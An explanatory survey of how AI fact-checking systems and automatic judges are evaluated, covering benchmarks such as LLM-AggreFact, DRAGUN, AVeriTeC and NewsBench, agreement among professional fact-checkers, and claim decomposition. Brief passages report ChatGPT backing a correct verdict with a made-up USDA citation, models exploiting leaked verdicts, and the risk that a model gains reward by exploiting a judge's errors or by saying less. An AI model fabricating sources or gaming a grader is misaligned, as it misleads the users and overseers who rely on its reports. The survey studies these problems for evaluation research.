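LLM-AggreFact asks whether a given document supports a given statement. It suits a common oversight task, in which a model has summarised a report and somebody needs to know whether the summary added anything. The test combines eleven datasets, with 29,320 claims in all, and uses balanced accuracy:

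$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of supported claims accepted} + \text{share of unsupported claims rejected}}{2}$$

A system that accepts everything therefore scores 50%, however rare unsupported claims are. The final score is the plain average over the eleven datasets.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a system that splits a claim into parts, asks two or three commercial models questions about them, and combines the answers by a fixed rule. It accepts a contradiction only if two models agree on it. The system's average score was 79.51, with a 95% interval of 78.47 to 80.53. The best entry on the public leaderboard on 15 November 2026, nimble-v4-max, had 79.45, which falls within that interval, so the two are tied.

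GauntletScore also had no clear advantage over the strongest of its own models. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it scored 80.00, and that model scored 79.63 by judging each claim whole, a difference well within the margin of error. The procedure did change the mix of errors. Compared with another of its models on the full test, GauntletScore rejected more unsupported claims (77.2% against 66.6%) but accepted fewer supported ones (81.9% against 89.1%). An overseer who wants to catch fabrications might accept the extra false alarms.

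Each claim in this test came with its only permitted evidence, so Hobbs and Hinson had to switch off GauntletScore's web search, weighing of several sources and checking of causal claims. The score therefore doesn't measure how well GauntletScore does those things. The test labels are public, so any model on the leaderboard may have been trained on them. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, and they keep its code and prompts private. However, they froze the system before the test and published its answer to every claim, so others can recompute the score.

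### DRAGUN, a test of lateral reading

The shared task DRAGUN (Detection, Retrieval, and Augmented Generation for Understanding News) comes closest to testing what Wineburg and McGrew observed. Zhang and colleagues organised it for the 2025 round of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. Its 30 news articles date from 2019 to 2021 and come from 28 outlets of varied politics, including two that specialise in conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

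Each system ranks its ten questions for the reader by importance. Each question must ask about one thing in at most 300 characters. The 250-word report can cite up to three passages per sentence. All systems search for these passages in the same stored collection of 11 million web documents.

Three assessors researched each article independently on the open web before they saw any system's work. They were told to investigate the publisher, the author, the main claims and the wider context. One of them then merged the three lists into a rubric of at most ten questions with short expected answers. The rubric weights "have to know" questions at 4, "good to know" questions at 2 and "nice to know" questions at 1.

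To see how the scoring works, suppose that the article is a newspaper story repeating the Norland institute's claim, and that the rubric has three questions:

| Rubric question | Weight | Expected answer | System's closest question | System's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who funds the institute? | 4 | (a) Mostly an employers' federation; (b) the federation campaigned for the tax cut | Very similar | Gives (a), omits (b) |
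| How far has unemployment fallen since the tax cut? | 2 | From 6% to 4% | Similar | Gives only the 4% |
| When did the institute open? | 1 | 2009 | None | Gives 2012 |

For the questions, "very similar" earns 1, "similar" earns 0.5 and anything else earns 0. Each value is multiplied by the weight, and the total is divided by the sum of the weights:

$$\frac{4 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0}{4 + 2 + 1} = \frac{5}{7} \approx 0.71$$

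For the report, each expected answer earns 1 if the report gives it, 0.5 if the report gives part of it and 0 otherwise. The funding question has two expected answers, so the score uses their average:

$$\frac{4 \times \frac{1 + 0}{2} + 2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0}{7} = \frac{3}{7} \approx 0.43$$

The wrong opening date counts toward a separate contradiction score, here 1/7. That score does not affect the ranking, so a system ranks no lower for guessing 2012 than for leaving the date out.

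The submitted reports seldom contradicted the rubric but left most of it out. Assessors compared 28 sets of reports with the 551 expected answers and found full support in 5.0% of the comparisons, partial support in 7.8% and a contradiction in 0.8%. The length limit accounts for some of the omissions, since an article had 18 expected answers on average. Collectively, the systems did better on questions. When Zhang and colleagues took the best match from any system for each rubric question, the combined score was high for most articles, but no single system reliably produced most of the right questions.

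Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues (2026) describe one entry in *From Questions to Trust Reports*. They prompted a small OpenAI model to ask about a publisher's reputation, possible biases, ownership and funding, which is close to writing lateral reading into the instructions. Their published scores average 0.14 for questions and 0.08 for reports over the 30 articles, and the reports scored zero on nine of them. They ran out of time to add a planned correction step, so this is weak evidence against instructions in general. It does show that a sensible list of things to ask isn't enough to make a system pick the questions that matter for a particular article.

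Human assessment is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues also built an automatic judge from an open language model, gpt-oss-120b. They compared its ranking of the systems with the human one using Kendall's tau. If $C$ is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders, then, ignoring ties:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Tau was 0.678 for the question task, with 33 sets of submissions, and 0.872 for the report task, with 26. So the judge and the assessors ranked roughly 84% of pairs in the same order on the question task and roughly 94% on the report task.

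The judge's individual labels are less trustworthy than its rankings of systems. It matched the assessors on 86.7% of the report labels, but about 86% of the human labels were "none", so a judge that always chose "none" would have done about as well. Kappa was only 0.50 for reports and 0.47 for questions. The rankings are reliable because each system's score averages hundreds of labels, so many of the errors cancel out. That makes the judge useful for comparing systems similar to those of 2025. Using it to provide training rewards would be riskier, because a model could learn to exploit its errors.

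### Leaked evidence

A system that searches the web for a well-known false claim may find a fact-checker's article about it. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, measured how often this kind of leak occurs in MultiFC, a large benchmark that pairs claims from fact-checking sites with search results. They searched the results for addresses of fact-checking sites and for phrases such as "fake news reports that". Of 16,244 false or misleading claims, 69.7% had at least one result that matched. They then read the results for 100 of the remaining claims and found leaks for 32 of them.

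Models exploit these leaks. Glockner and colleagues trained a small language model on PolitiFact claims from MultiFC. It chose the right verdict for 59.3% of the claims with leaked evidence and 25.9% of the others. A version that saw the search results but not the claim did almost as well, at 59.2% and 23.0%, so the first model was very probably not comparing the claim with the evidence.

AVeriTeC's annotators used a search tool that showed only pages published before the claim. Existing fact-checks could still appear in the results, because Google sometimes gets dates wrong and another organisation may have checked the same claim earlier. Schlichtkrull and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the answers in the development set come from fact-checking sites. A date limit on searches also doesn't affect what a model learned in training. The original test claims end in December 2021, so a recent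 model may well have been trained on the published verdicts. The 2025 contest used 1,000 new claims, but Ullrich and Drchal acknowledge that their newer model's training data probably included more about these claims than older models' data did.

In everyday use, consulting an existing fact-check is good practice, and Glockner and colleagues recommend building tools that do it. Leakage undermines a score only when the score is meant to measure how a system would handle a claim that nobody has checked yet. For that purpose, there is no good substitute for testing on claims newer than the model.

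### Counter-evidence that does not exist

Most benchmarks assume that evidence contradicting a false claim exists somewhere. Glockner and colleagues tested this assumption by reading how PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checking site, had refuted 100 false claims. They set aside 25, mostly about images or scam pages. Fact-checkers had refuted only 20 of the other 75 with evidence that directly contradicted the claim.

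In 49 cases, the refutation depended on knowing where the claim came from. One claim was that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. Nobody had published, or had reason to publish, a statement that vaccine production would spare sharks. The fact-checkers found that the claim was based on the belief that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks, and refuted that belief. In 14 of the 49 cases, the source was not credible, for example because it was satire.

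This is a serious problem for benchmarks because it concerns the habit fact-checkers rely on most. A system that searches only for contradictions would find none about the sharks and might answer "not enough information". That answer is defensible given what it found, but it would be marked wrong because the gold label is "refuted". Training on such labels could teach the system to call claims false merely because they sound like rumours.

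AVeriTeC partly addresses this by recording who made each claim, when and where, and by allowing questions about that person's reasons. However, Schlichtkrull and colleagues do not guarantee that the evidence identifies the source of a claim. The figure of 20 out of 75 is also a rough estimate, since it comes from two American sites and some refutations combined several strategies. Even if the true share were twice as high, a benchmark based only on direct contradictions would leave out about half of fact-checkers' work.

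### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, audited 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, including SciFact and all eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact. They had four language models judge every item, then used other models to select cases where a judge disagreed with the gold label for plausible reasons. People examined these 344 items and found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous items, together about 16% of the full set. The true share could be higher, because nobody re-examined items where the models agreed with a wrong label.

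The right answer for many of the ambiguous items depended on what a reader may assume. In one, a document about football mentions "United" and the statement says "Red Devils", a nickname of Manchester United. The document supports the statement only if outside knowledge counts. Correcting and removing such items moved MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, from second to fifth out of nine in the ranking.

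The corrections matter for the GauntletScore result. Its widest margin came on AggreFact-CNN, a dataset of news summaries, where it caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims and one of its component models caught 21. In Seo and colleagues' sample from the same dataset, the number of unsupported items fell from 47 to 21 after the audit. If the full test set has similar problems, some of the 33 claims GauntletScore caught were actually supported. Without AggreFact-CNN, its lead over that component model shrinks from 1.66 points to 0.90.

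"Unsupported" labels may be less reliable in general than "supported" ones, because showing that a document lacks something is harder than pointing to a sentence that contains it. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), annotators confirmed 97% of one automatic checker's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

Verdicts on open-web claims are no more reliable. When the second team re-annotated 100 AVeriTeC claims, its labels matched the first team's on about 71% of them, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.619 if all four labels are treated as equally likely by chance. HerO's 75.2% is therefore near the rate at which two groups of people agree, although the comparison is loose because the final gold labels had passed an extra check. Small differences between systems will mean little until researchers correct wrong labels and report ambiguous claims separately.

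### Right verdicts for bad reasons

Schlichtkrull and colleagues give an example of a correct verdict backed by invented evidence. They asked ChatGPT about a claim that a cup of dandelion greens provides 535% of the recommended daily vitamin K and 112% of the vitamin A. ChatGPT correctly answered "supported" but cited a nonexistent statement by the US Department of Agriculture. Verifying the claim with real evidence required several sources and a calculation.

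AVeriTeC's evidence requirement is meant to deny credit in such cases, and it often does. But the score compares a system's answers with the reference answers, not with the pages the system cites, so an invented answer that happens to match the reference still counts. DRAGUN has the same gap. A model that recalls from memory that Vox Media owns *The Verge* can cite an unrelated passage and still get as much credit as one that looked it up. Its report would be correct on that point, but its memory would not help with an outlet that opened last month.

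Fact-checkers have begun to build their own test, which includes sourcing. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British charity Full Fact, describes how leading chatbots answered the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's staff scored the answers by hand for accuracy, sourcing, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. None of the chatbots repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions, but some presented outdated information as current or gave the rules of one UK nation as if they applied to all four. With this kind of scoring, assessors can penalise a missing or poor source even when the answer is correct. But because they work from the finished answer, they cannot tell whether a chatbot consulted a source before answering or found a matching one afterwards.

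## Automated systems and professional fact-checkers on the same claims

The most direct way to compare a system with professional fact-checkers is to give both the same claims. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how often professionals agree with each other, because when two professionals differ, no system can agree with both.

### How far professionals agree

Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, measured this while building a benchmark for chatbots' answers about news and politics. They work for Forum AI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They broke the answers into single claims, and specialists with fact-checking experience looked for outside evidence and marked each claim true or false. The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does:

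$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed share of disagreements and $D_e$ is the share that random labelling in the same proportions would produce. On a test set of about 300 claims, alpha was only 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.51. Alpha was 0.83 when experts sorted sources cited by chatbots into six types, such as primary, scholarly and journalistic.

The experts disagreed on roughly one claim in five, which is better agreement than an alpha of 0.39 might suggest. About 20% of the test claims were unsupported, so random labelling at that rate would produce disagreement on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of claims. An alpha of 0.39 means the experts disagreed 61% as often as that, or on about 20% of claims.

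The experts also wrote down their reasons, and most of their disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. The instructions reserved "false" for claims that evidence clearly contradicted, and told experts to mark ambiguous claims "true". One claim was that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could find the same speeches and still disagree about whether they represent "most states", and further searching would probably not settle it.

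Sorting sources by type is easier, because experts can recognise a newspaper without investigating it. The experts also judged whether a state controls a media outlet's editorial decisions, which is closer to lateral reading. Alpha for that question was 0.93 on the sources used to develop the guidelines but 0.69 when new experts labelled new sources. The higher agreement on sources therefore depends partly on which question the experts answered.

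Professionals agreed to a similar extent in an earlier study, *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021). Three fact-checkers researched 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged as worth checking, and labeled each one true, misleading or false, or said that they couldn't tell. All three chose the same label for 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. The version of kappa for more than two judges was 0.38. The fact-checkers also rated accuracy on a finer scale, and their ratings correlated at 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the others.

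### Agreement between organisations

Fact-checking organisations seem to agree much more often when researchers compare their published verdicts. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, used software to find 749 Snopes articles from 2016 to 2022 that matched a PolitiFact article on the same claim. The ratings were identical for 521 (69.6%). Lee and colleagues read the other 228 and concluded that only one was a real contradiction.

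Some of their reasons for discounting the rest are better than others. In 57 cases the software had paired different claims, such as "five people died" and "only one person died" in the riot at the US Capitol. Leaving those out raises the rate of identical ratings to about 75%. In 98 cases Snopes used a label that PolitiFact doesn't have, such as "miscaptioned". But in another 59 the organisations focused on different aspects of the same claim. Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise "false", while PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because the budgets for their offices had gone up. Readers would learn much the same from either article, but a test that uses one site's ratings as the reference would mark the other's wrong.

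The two sites also aren't fully independent, and some of their ratings may match because their fact-checkers read each other's work. Snopes gave an "unproven" rating to a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine shortly before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated the claim "false" and cited the Snopes article. Timing explained 13 of the mismatches.

Fact-checkers disagree mostly about statements in the middle of the scale. Chloe Lim's 2018 comparison of PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker found, according to Lee and colleagues, that the two agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on ambiguous statements. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the same two organisations on statements that Donald Trump made as president. Across 109 statements, the correlation between their ratings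 was 0.45. They agreed almost perfectly on the statements PolitiFact had rated "pants on fire", its lowest grade, but the *Post*'s ratings of PolitiFact's "half true" statements looked nearly random. For example, the *Post* gave its worst rating to Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection, but PolitiFact called it half true because he had once received an award for donating land.

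PolitiFact and the *Post* hardly ever disagreed about whether a statement was false at all. PolitiFact rated 64 of Trump's statements true or mostly true, and only one of them appeared in the *Post*'s list of false and misleading statements. This evidence is limited because a statement could also be missing from the list if the *Post* hadn't checked it. The list omitted 22.6% of the statements that PolitiFact rated half true or worse.

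The journalism institute Poynter (2017), responding to an early version of Lim's study, described rating a claim as "an editorial, not a scientific, method". That is fair for the choice between "false" and "mostly false", but much less so for the choice between true and false.

Another reason for the high agreement is that organisations mostly choose claims they already doubt. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that only 8.0% of verdicts were "true" on about 118,000 claims checked by 39 organisations. By comparison, 51.4% of verdicts were "true" when users asked the chatbot Grok to check posts. In *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023), the professional fact-checks that people linked under the same tweet agreed 97.9% of the time on whether it was misleading. If nearly all such tweets are misleading, two careless organisations would also agree most of the time. The claims in *NewsBench* came from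 chatbots' answers and were mostly true, even though Wilde and colleagues raised the share of unsupported claims in the test set to 20%. Agreement on *NewsBench* is therefore not directly comparable with agreement between organisations.

### Models against published verdicts

Published verdicts are plentiful, so researchers often use them to test models. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. For each claim, a model chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or indicated that it lacked enough information. Standard models working from memory had macro-F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not consistently score higher. Where scores rose, the average gain was 0.06, and one Gemini reasoning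 model scored 0.03 lower than its standard counterpart.

The models scored much higher when given summaries of PolitiFact articles. The software retrieved the three, six or nine summaries most similar to the claim, and GPT-4o's score rose to 0.90 with nine. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited by their access to good information and not by how they reason about it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. With six summaries, the right article was among them 98% of the time, so a model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying its verdict. Summaries that included the evidence but not the verdicts would have tested the conclusion.

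The kind of leak Glockner and colleagues measured also affects the results for web search. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but 46% of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article that supplied the reference verdict. The two Gemini models with search did worse than their counterparts without it and cited almost nothing.

The six-point scale also accounts for some of the low scores. PolitiFact rates inaccurate statements "false" and those that are also ridiculous "pants on fire", but a model that confuses these two ratings loses as many points as one that confuses "false" with "true". DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3 was nearly 70% accurate when choosing only between true and false. On the full scale, it correctly identified 10% of the true claims and 47% of the mostly true ones.

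Leaving out the claims a model declines to classify can also distort the comparison. Saju and colleagues tested five older models on 61,514 published verdicts in 30 languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73.3% of the claims it classified, but it declined to classify 43%, so it gave the right verdict for only about 42% of the full set. The smallest version of Llama 3.1 was 62.7% accurate and declined 10.4%, so it was right on about 56% of the full set. GPT-4o is better for someone who wants to rely on the verdicts it gives, while the small Llama model is better for roughly sorting the full set.

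Newer models follow the professionals' scale more closely. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a check in which GPT-5.4 scored 2,159 PolitiFact claims for how misleading they were. The average score was 0.37 for true claims, 0.55 for mostly true, 0.77 for mostly false and 0.90 for false. These averages are in the right order, but they don't show how often the model would have misjudged a single claim. PolitiFact's articles may also have been in the model's training data.

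### Crowd workers as the standard

Before researchers hired professionals for such comparisons, they often used crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. The best-known of these earlier comparisons involved SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei, Yang and colleagues described in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SAFE splits a long answer into individual facts, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, and drops any that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, a language model writes several Google queries and uses the results to classify the fact as supported or not. Wilde and colleagues cite SAFE as one precedent for their own method, which extracts claims and then checks them one at a time.

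On about 16,000 facts, SAFE's labels matched the crowd workers' 72% of the time. The researchers examined a random 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. SAFE was also more than 20 times cheaper than the crowd workers. The result helped popularize automatic checking of long answers, and some people took it to mean that a model could check facts better than humans.

SAFE outperformed individual crowd workers under particular conditions. The crowd workers checked the facts against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web, and SAFE's developers settled the disagreements. Professionals would have been harder to outperform than individual crowd workers, who tend to be inconsistent.

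Averaging the judgements of several untrained people removes much of the inconsistency. Allen and colleagues showed 1,128 Americans the headlines and opening sentences of the same 207 articles that the professionals had researched. When the publisher's name was visible, the average rating of eight people correlated at 0.58 with the professionals' average. The professionals' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62, which was not significantly higher. With 22 people, the crowd's correlation rose to 0.66. The comparison slightly favours the crowd, because an average of three professionals is steadier than any one professional's ratings and therefore easier to correlate with. Still, researchers who claim that a system beat "human annotators" should say whether it beat one person or the average of a group.

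### Claims less than a day old

Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days instead of using crowd workers or existing fact-checks. The fact-checkers reviewed 174 claims, each published within the previous 24 hours, and the researchers' system, RealTiCheck, checked the same claims. RealTiCheck searches the web for news about a claim, uses language models to judge whether each piece of evidence supports the claim, and combines the judgements into a verdict of "supported" or "not supported".

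RealTiCheck labels a claim "supported" when the share of evidence supporting it meets a threshold. If the system found eight articles about the Norland claim and three supported it, the share would be 37.5%, so the claim would pass at a threshold of 25% and fail at 75%. Professionals agreed with 88% of the system's "supported" verdicts at the 75% threshold, and F1 for that label was 0.83 at the 25% threshold. An editor about to publish would want the stricter 75% threshold, while one sorting hundreds of claims to decide which to investigate might prefer the more balanced 25% threshold. Arya and colleagues found that a simple majority vote among the evidence often did worse than a well-chosen threshold.

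On claims where the professionals were unanimous, F1 for the "supported" label rose to 0.87, so some of RealTiCheck's apparent errors were on claims that also divided the professionals. But if the professionals had labeled 70% of the claims "supported", a program that always gave that answer would have scored 0.82. The precision of 0.88 is harder to get that way, so it is better evidence that RealTiCheck is useful.

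Arya and colleagues tested source filters on existing benchmarks. Using only mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, using only relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and applying both filters improved it by 19.1%.

The news filter is a crude substitute for lateral reading. The fact-checkers whom Wineburg and McGrew observed looked up unfamiliar sources one by one, whereas a filter applies a decision somebody made in advance. It would exclude the Norland institute's website, but also the national statistics office's. A threshold on the share of articles can't replace triangulation either, because by itself it counts reprints of one press release as separate support.

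### The *NewsBench* judge and the experts

Wilde and colleagues also built an automatic judge, a program that uses GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, to check claims as their experts did. It receives the user's question, the full answer and the date, and can search the web for evidence. They refined its instructions on about 200 labelled claims, then tested it on the 300 claims on which the experts had often disagreed. More senior experts had settled those disagreements to produce a final label for each claim.

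The judge was less accurate than a program that passed every claim (74% against about 80%), but its macro-F1 was higher (0.69 against 0.44) because it detected some of the unsupported claims. The published averages imply that it caught about three quarters of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected about a quarter of the supported ones. Since most claims were supported, roughly half of its "false" verdicts contradicted the experts.

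Some of those verdicts may have been right. In a senior fact-checker review of more than 200 claims that the judge had flagged and the experts had passed, 60% of the flags were correct or pointed to a real ambiguity or technical problem. For example, one answer had stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some were still in force. Including the flags that the experts had agreed with from the start, Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible.

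That estimate is generous. The experts were told to mark ambiguous claims "true", so flagging an ambiguous claim is a mistake under the benchmark's rules, even if it might seem reasonable to an editor. The 85% also depends on how many flags initially matched the experts' labels. If only half did, as on the test set, the figure would be 80%. The review also covered only one kind of disagreement, so it could only improve the judge's record. A fairer test would also have included some claims that the judge had passed and the experts had rejected.

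The review is encouraging for an overseer, though in a more limited way. The Iran example is the sort of small overstatement that a busy expert misses, and checking a false alarm takes only the overseer's time. Later experiments on oversight combine human and AI raters for this reason. The judge is less suitable for grading a model without supervision, because nobody checks the false alarms.

### Good sources and accurate claims

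Wilde and colleagues nevertheless used their judges to grade four models, giving each the same 3,135 questions and access to web search. A response passed on accuracy if the judge found no false claim in it. A separate judge, built on GPT-5.2, classified the cited sources, and fixed rules turned its classifications into a score out of 100. The results are for the models as of 10 May 2026.

| Model | Responses with no false claim | Claims per response | False claims | Source score |
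|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 13.9 | 0.85% | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 11.5 | 3.07% | 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.9% | 17.0 | 4.30% | 81.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.1% | 19.0 | 3.62% | 73.7 |

Better sources did not mean more accurate claims. Claude had the best sources but made at least one false claim in 41.1% of its responses, while GPT-5.5 was by far the most accurate but had nearly the worst sources. Four models are far too few to establish a general relationship, but they show that one score can't substitute for the other. The source score depends on what kind of outlet a model cites, not whether the cited page supports the sentence, so a model could get full marks for citing a reputable newspaper that it had misread.

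Response length affects the accuracy column because a single false claim makes the whole response count as a failure. Grok's claims were false slightly less often than Claude's, but Grok made more claims per response, so its responses failed a little more often.

GPT-5.5, which came first, also powers part of the accuracy judge. It may make a factual error in an answer and then accept the same error as the judge, particularly if it doesn't search. The judge built on GPT-5.2 ranked GPT-5.5 third for sources, so OpenAI's models don't automatically rank one another first, but shared factual errors are less likely to affect how a judge classifies an outlet. GPT-5.5's lead is large and may well be real. Repeating the grading with another company's model as the judge would be a cheap way to check.

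The judge's error rate on the test set can't be applied directly to this table. A judge that wrongly rejected a quarter of all supported claims would have flagged at least a fifth of each model's output, but this one flagged less than 5%. Either the test claims were much harder than typical ones, or the judge worked differently in the two settings. In both cases, nobody can tell from the test how many of the flags behind the ranking were mistaken.

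### What "expert level" can mean

The *NewsBench* judge performs at expert level if that means agreeing with experts as well as experts agree with one another. The published averages imply an alpha of roughly 0.4 between the judge and the final labels, and the alpha among the experts was 0.39.

The judge matched 74% of the final labels, well short of the roughly 90% that the average expert would have matched if two experts labelled each claim. That estimate assumes that when the two experts differed, which happened on about one claim in five, one of them had to be right. The comparison unfairly favours the experts, because their own labels helped to determine the final ones. A fair test would need another expert who had no part in setting the labels.

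Testing a system only on claims where professional fact-checkers were unanimous gives a cleaner standard, because disagreement among them can't explain its errors. In Allen and colleagues' study, a large enough crowd ranked a true article above one that wasn't true at least 90% of the time when the professionals had been unanimous, and 74% to 78% of the time when they hadn't. But the professionals were unanimous on only about half of the articles, and nobody knows beforehand which claims will divide them, so an overseer can't use a high score on unanimous claims to judge how far to trust the system's next verdict.

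Benchmarks usually give disputed claims a single label anyway. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a companion paper to *NewsBench*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) accept that reasonable experts sometimes disagree deeply. They then put the question to a larger group and, if that group can't agree either, take a majority vote. A system that sides with three experts against four is then penalised as much as one that contradicts all seven. If benchmarks kept the votes along with the labels, they could accept either verdict on an evenly split claim and still penalise a system for getting a unanimous one wrong.

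## Experiments on splitting claims into parts

SAFE, GauntletScore and the *NewsBench* judge all check text in pieces, as a fact-checker does when one sentence makes several statements. Splitting often lowers accuracy when researchers run the same system with and without it, even though short claims are easier to search for and judge than long ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the evidence on claim decomposition "explicitly mixed".

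### The procedure

As an algorithm, claim decomposition has five steps:

1. Pick out the statements that evidence could support or contradict.
2. Rewrite each one so that it makes sense on its own. "It halved after the tax cut" becomes "Unemployment in Norland halved after the tax cut of 2021", because a search for the original wording would find nothing useful.
3. Search for evidence on each part separately.
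4. Label each part by comparing it with the evidence. Researchers call the model that does this the verifier.
5. Combine the labels into a verdict on the whole claim.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) tests the first two steps on their own. It introduces Claimify, which uses a language model to extract claims, and compares it with similar programs on three criteria: whether the source text implies each extracted claim, whether the claims cover everything checkable, and whether each claim keeps the context its verdict depends on. The source text implied 99% of Claimify's claims. Unlike the earlier programs, Claimify also looks for sentences that have several plausible readings even in context. These scores measure the quality of the extracted claims, which does not guarantee that the final verdict will be correct.

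### Factual precision

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used splitting to score long texts. They asked three systems of the time for biographies of 183 people. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 separate facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones, so one label per sentence would have hidden a lot. Their score, factual precision, is a simple fraction:

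$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{number of parts the evidence supports}}{\text{number of all parts}}$$

A model's score is the average over all the texts it wrote, excluding questions it declined to answer. Freelancers checked each fact against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

The Norland claim has four parts, and the evidence supports two of them, so its factual precision is 2/4, or 50%. But a program that works only from the wording would probably miss the implied cause, which leaves three parts and a score of 67%. If it also listed "Norland cut taxes in 2021" and "Norland has an economic institute" as parts, the score for the same sentence would rise to 4/5, or 80%.

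This happens because the formula gives every part equal weight. That is tolerable for a biography with 35 facts, but much less so for a single claim that depends on one of its parts. Factual precision also ignores what a text leaves out, so a model can raise its score by saying less. This becomes a problem when developers use the score as a training reward.

### How errors add up

A verdict on the whole claim needs a rule for combining the parts. The strictest rule accepts a claim only if the verifier accepts every part. Suppose that a claim has five parts, all true, and that the verifier judges each part correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. The claim then passes with probability

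$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

A verifier that judged the whole claim at once would do better on true claims even if it were right only 60% of the time. To pass a true five-part claim 90% of the time, a verifier that checked each part separately would have to be right about 97.9% of the time on each part.

Real errors are rarely independent because the parts of a claim often share evidence, and one misread article can cause several wrong judgements. If the verifier's errors always occurred together, the claim would pass 90% of the time. Most systems probably fall between that figure and the one for independent errors.

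A majority vote looks like an easy way to avoid the problem. With the same verifier and only two labels, "supported" and "refuted", the two rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Claim with five true parts passes | Claim with four true parts and one false part fails |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier must accept every part | 59% | 93% |
| Verifier must accept most parts | 99% | 5% |

The majority vote almost never rejects a true claim, but it accepts 95% of the claims with one false part. Voting works when several judges answer the same question, because their errors tend to cancel out. Each part of a claim is a different question, so four correct answers about the Norland institute don't make a fifth statement true. The strict rule's 93% includes some luck, because in 3.4% of cases the verifier misses the false part but wrongly rejects a true one.

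*CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) uses a rule with three labels. A claim is false if any part is false, and unverifiable if no part is false but at least one is unverifiable. Under this rule, the Norland claim is false because unemployment had fallen by only a third since the tax cut. The rule suits statements joined by "and", but a claim that either the tax cut or the recovery reduced unemployment would need only one true part to be true.

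Other systems ask the verifier for a score between 0 and 1 for each part, and average the scores in a way that gives low ones extra weight. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, used the harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{s_1} + \frac{1}{s_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{s_n}}$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores of the $n$ parts, and a claim passes if $H$ is above 0.5. If four parts score 0.95 and the fifth scores 0.1, $H$ is 0.35 and the claim fails. If the fifth scores 0.3, $H$ is 0.66 and the claim passes, even though the verifier rated that part as probably unsupported. Hu and colleagues accept this because taking the lowest score would let a single verifier error decide the verdict.

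### The same system with and without splitting

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini split texts using three published sets of instructions. FActScore's instructions are to split a text into the smallest possible facts, and VeriScore's are to extract only checkable ones. The third set comes from WiCE, a dataset of claims taken from Wikipedia. Several verifiers then judged the parts. The table shows balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50, on WiCE and on FELM, a collection of ChatGPT's answers to questions about world knowledge.

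| Splitting | WiCE: parts per claim | WiCE: AlignScore | WiCE: MiniCheck | FELM: parts per answer | FELM: MiniCheck | FELM: GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 54.8 | 80.0 | 1 | 56.8 | 65.3 |
| VeriScore | 2.6 | 52.2 | 74.7 | 5.1 | 59.0 | 67.3 |
| WiCE | 3.1 | 56.3 | 76.8 | 5.4 | 58.8 | 64.4 |
| FActScore | 3.9 | 56.9 | 71.1 | 8.7 | 56.3 | 57.9 |

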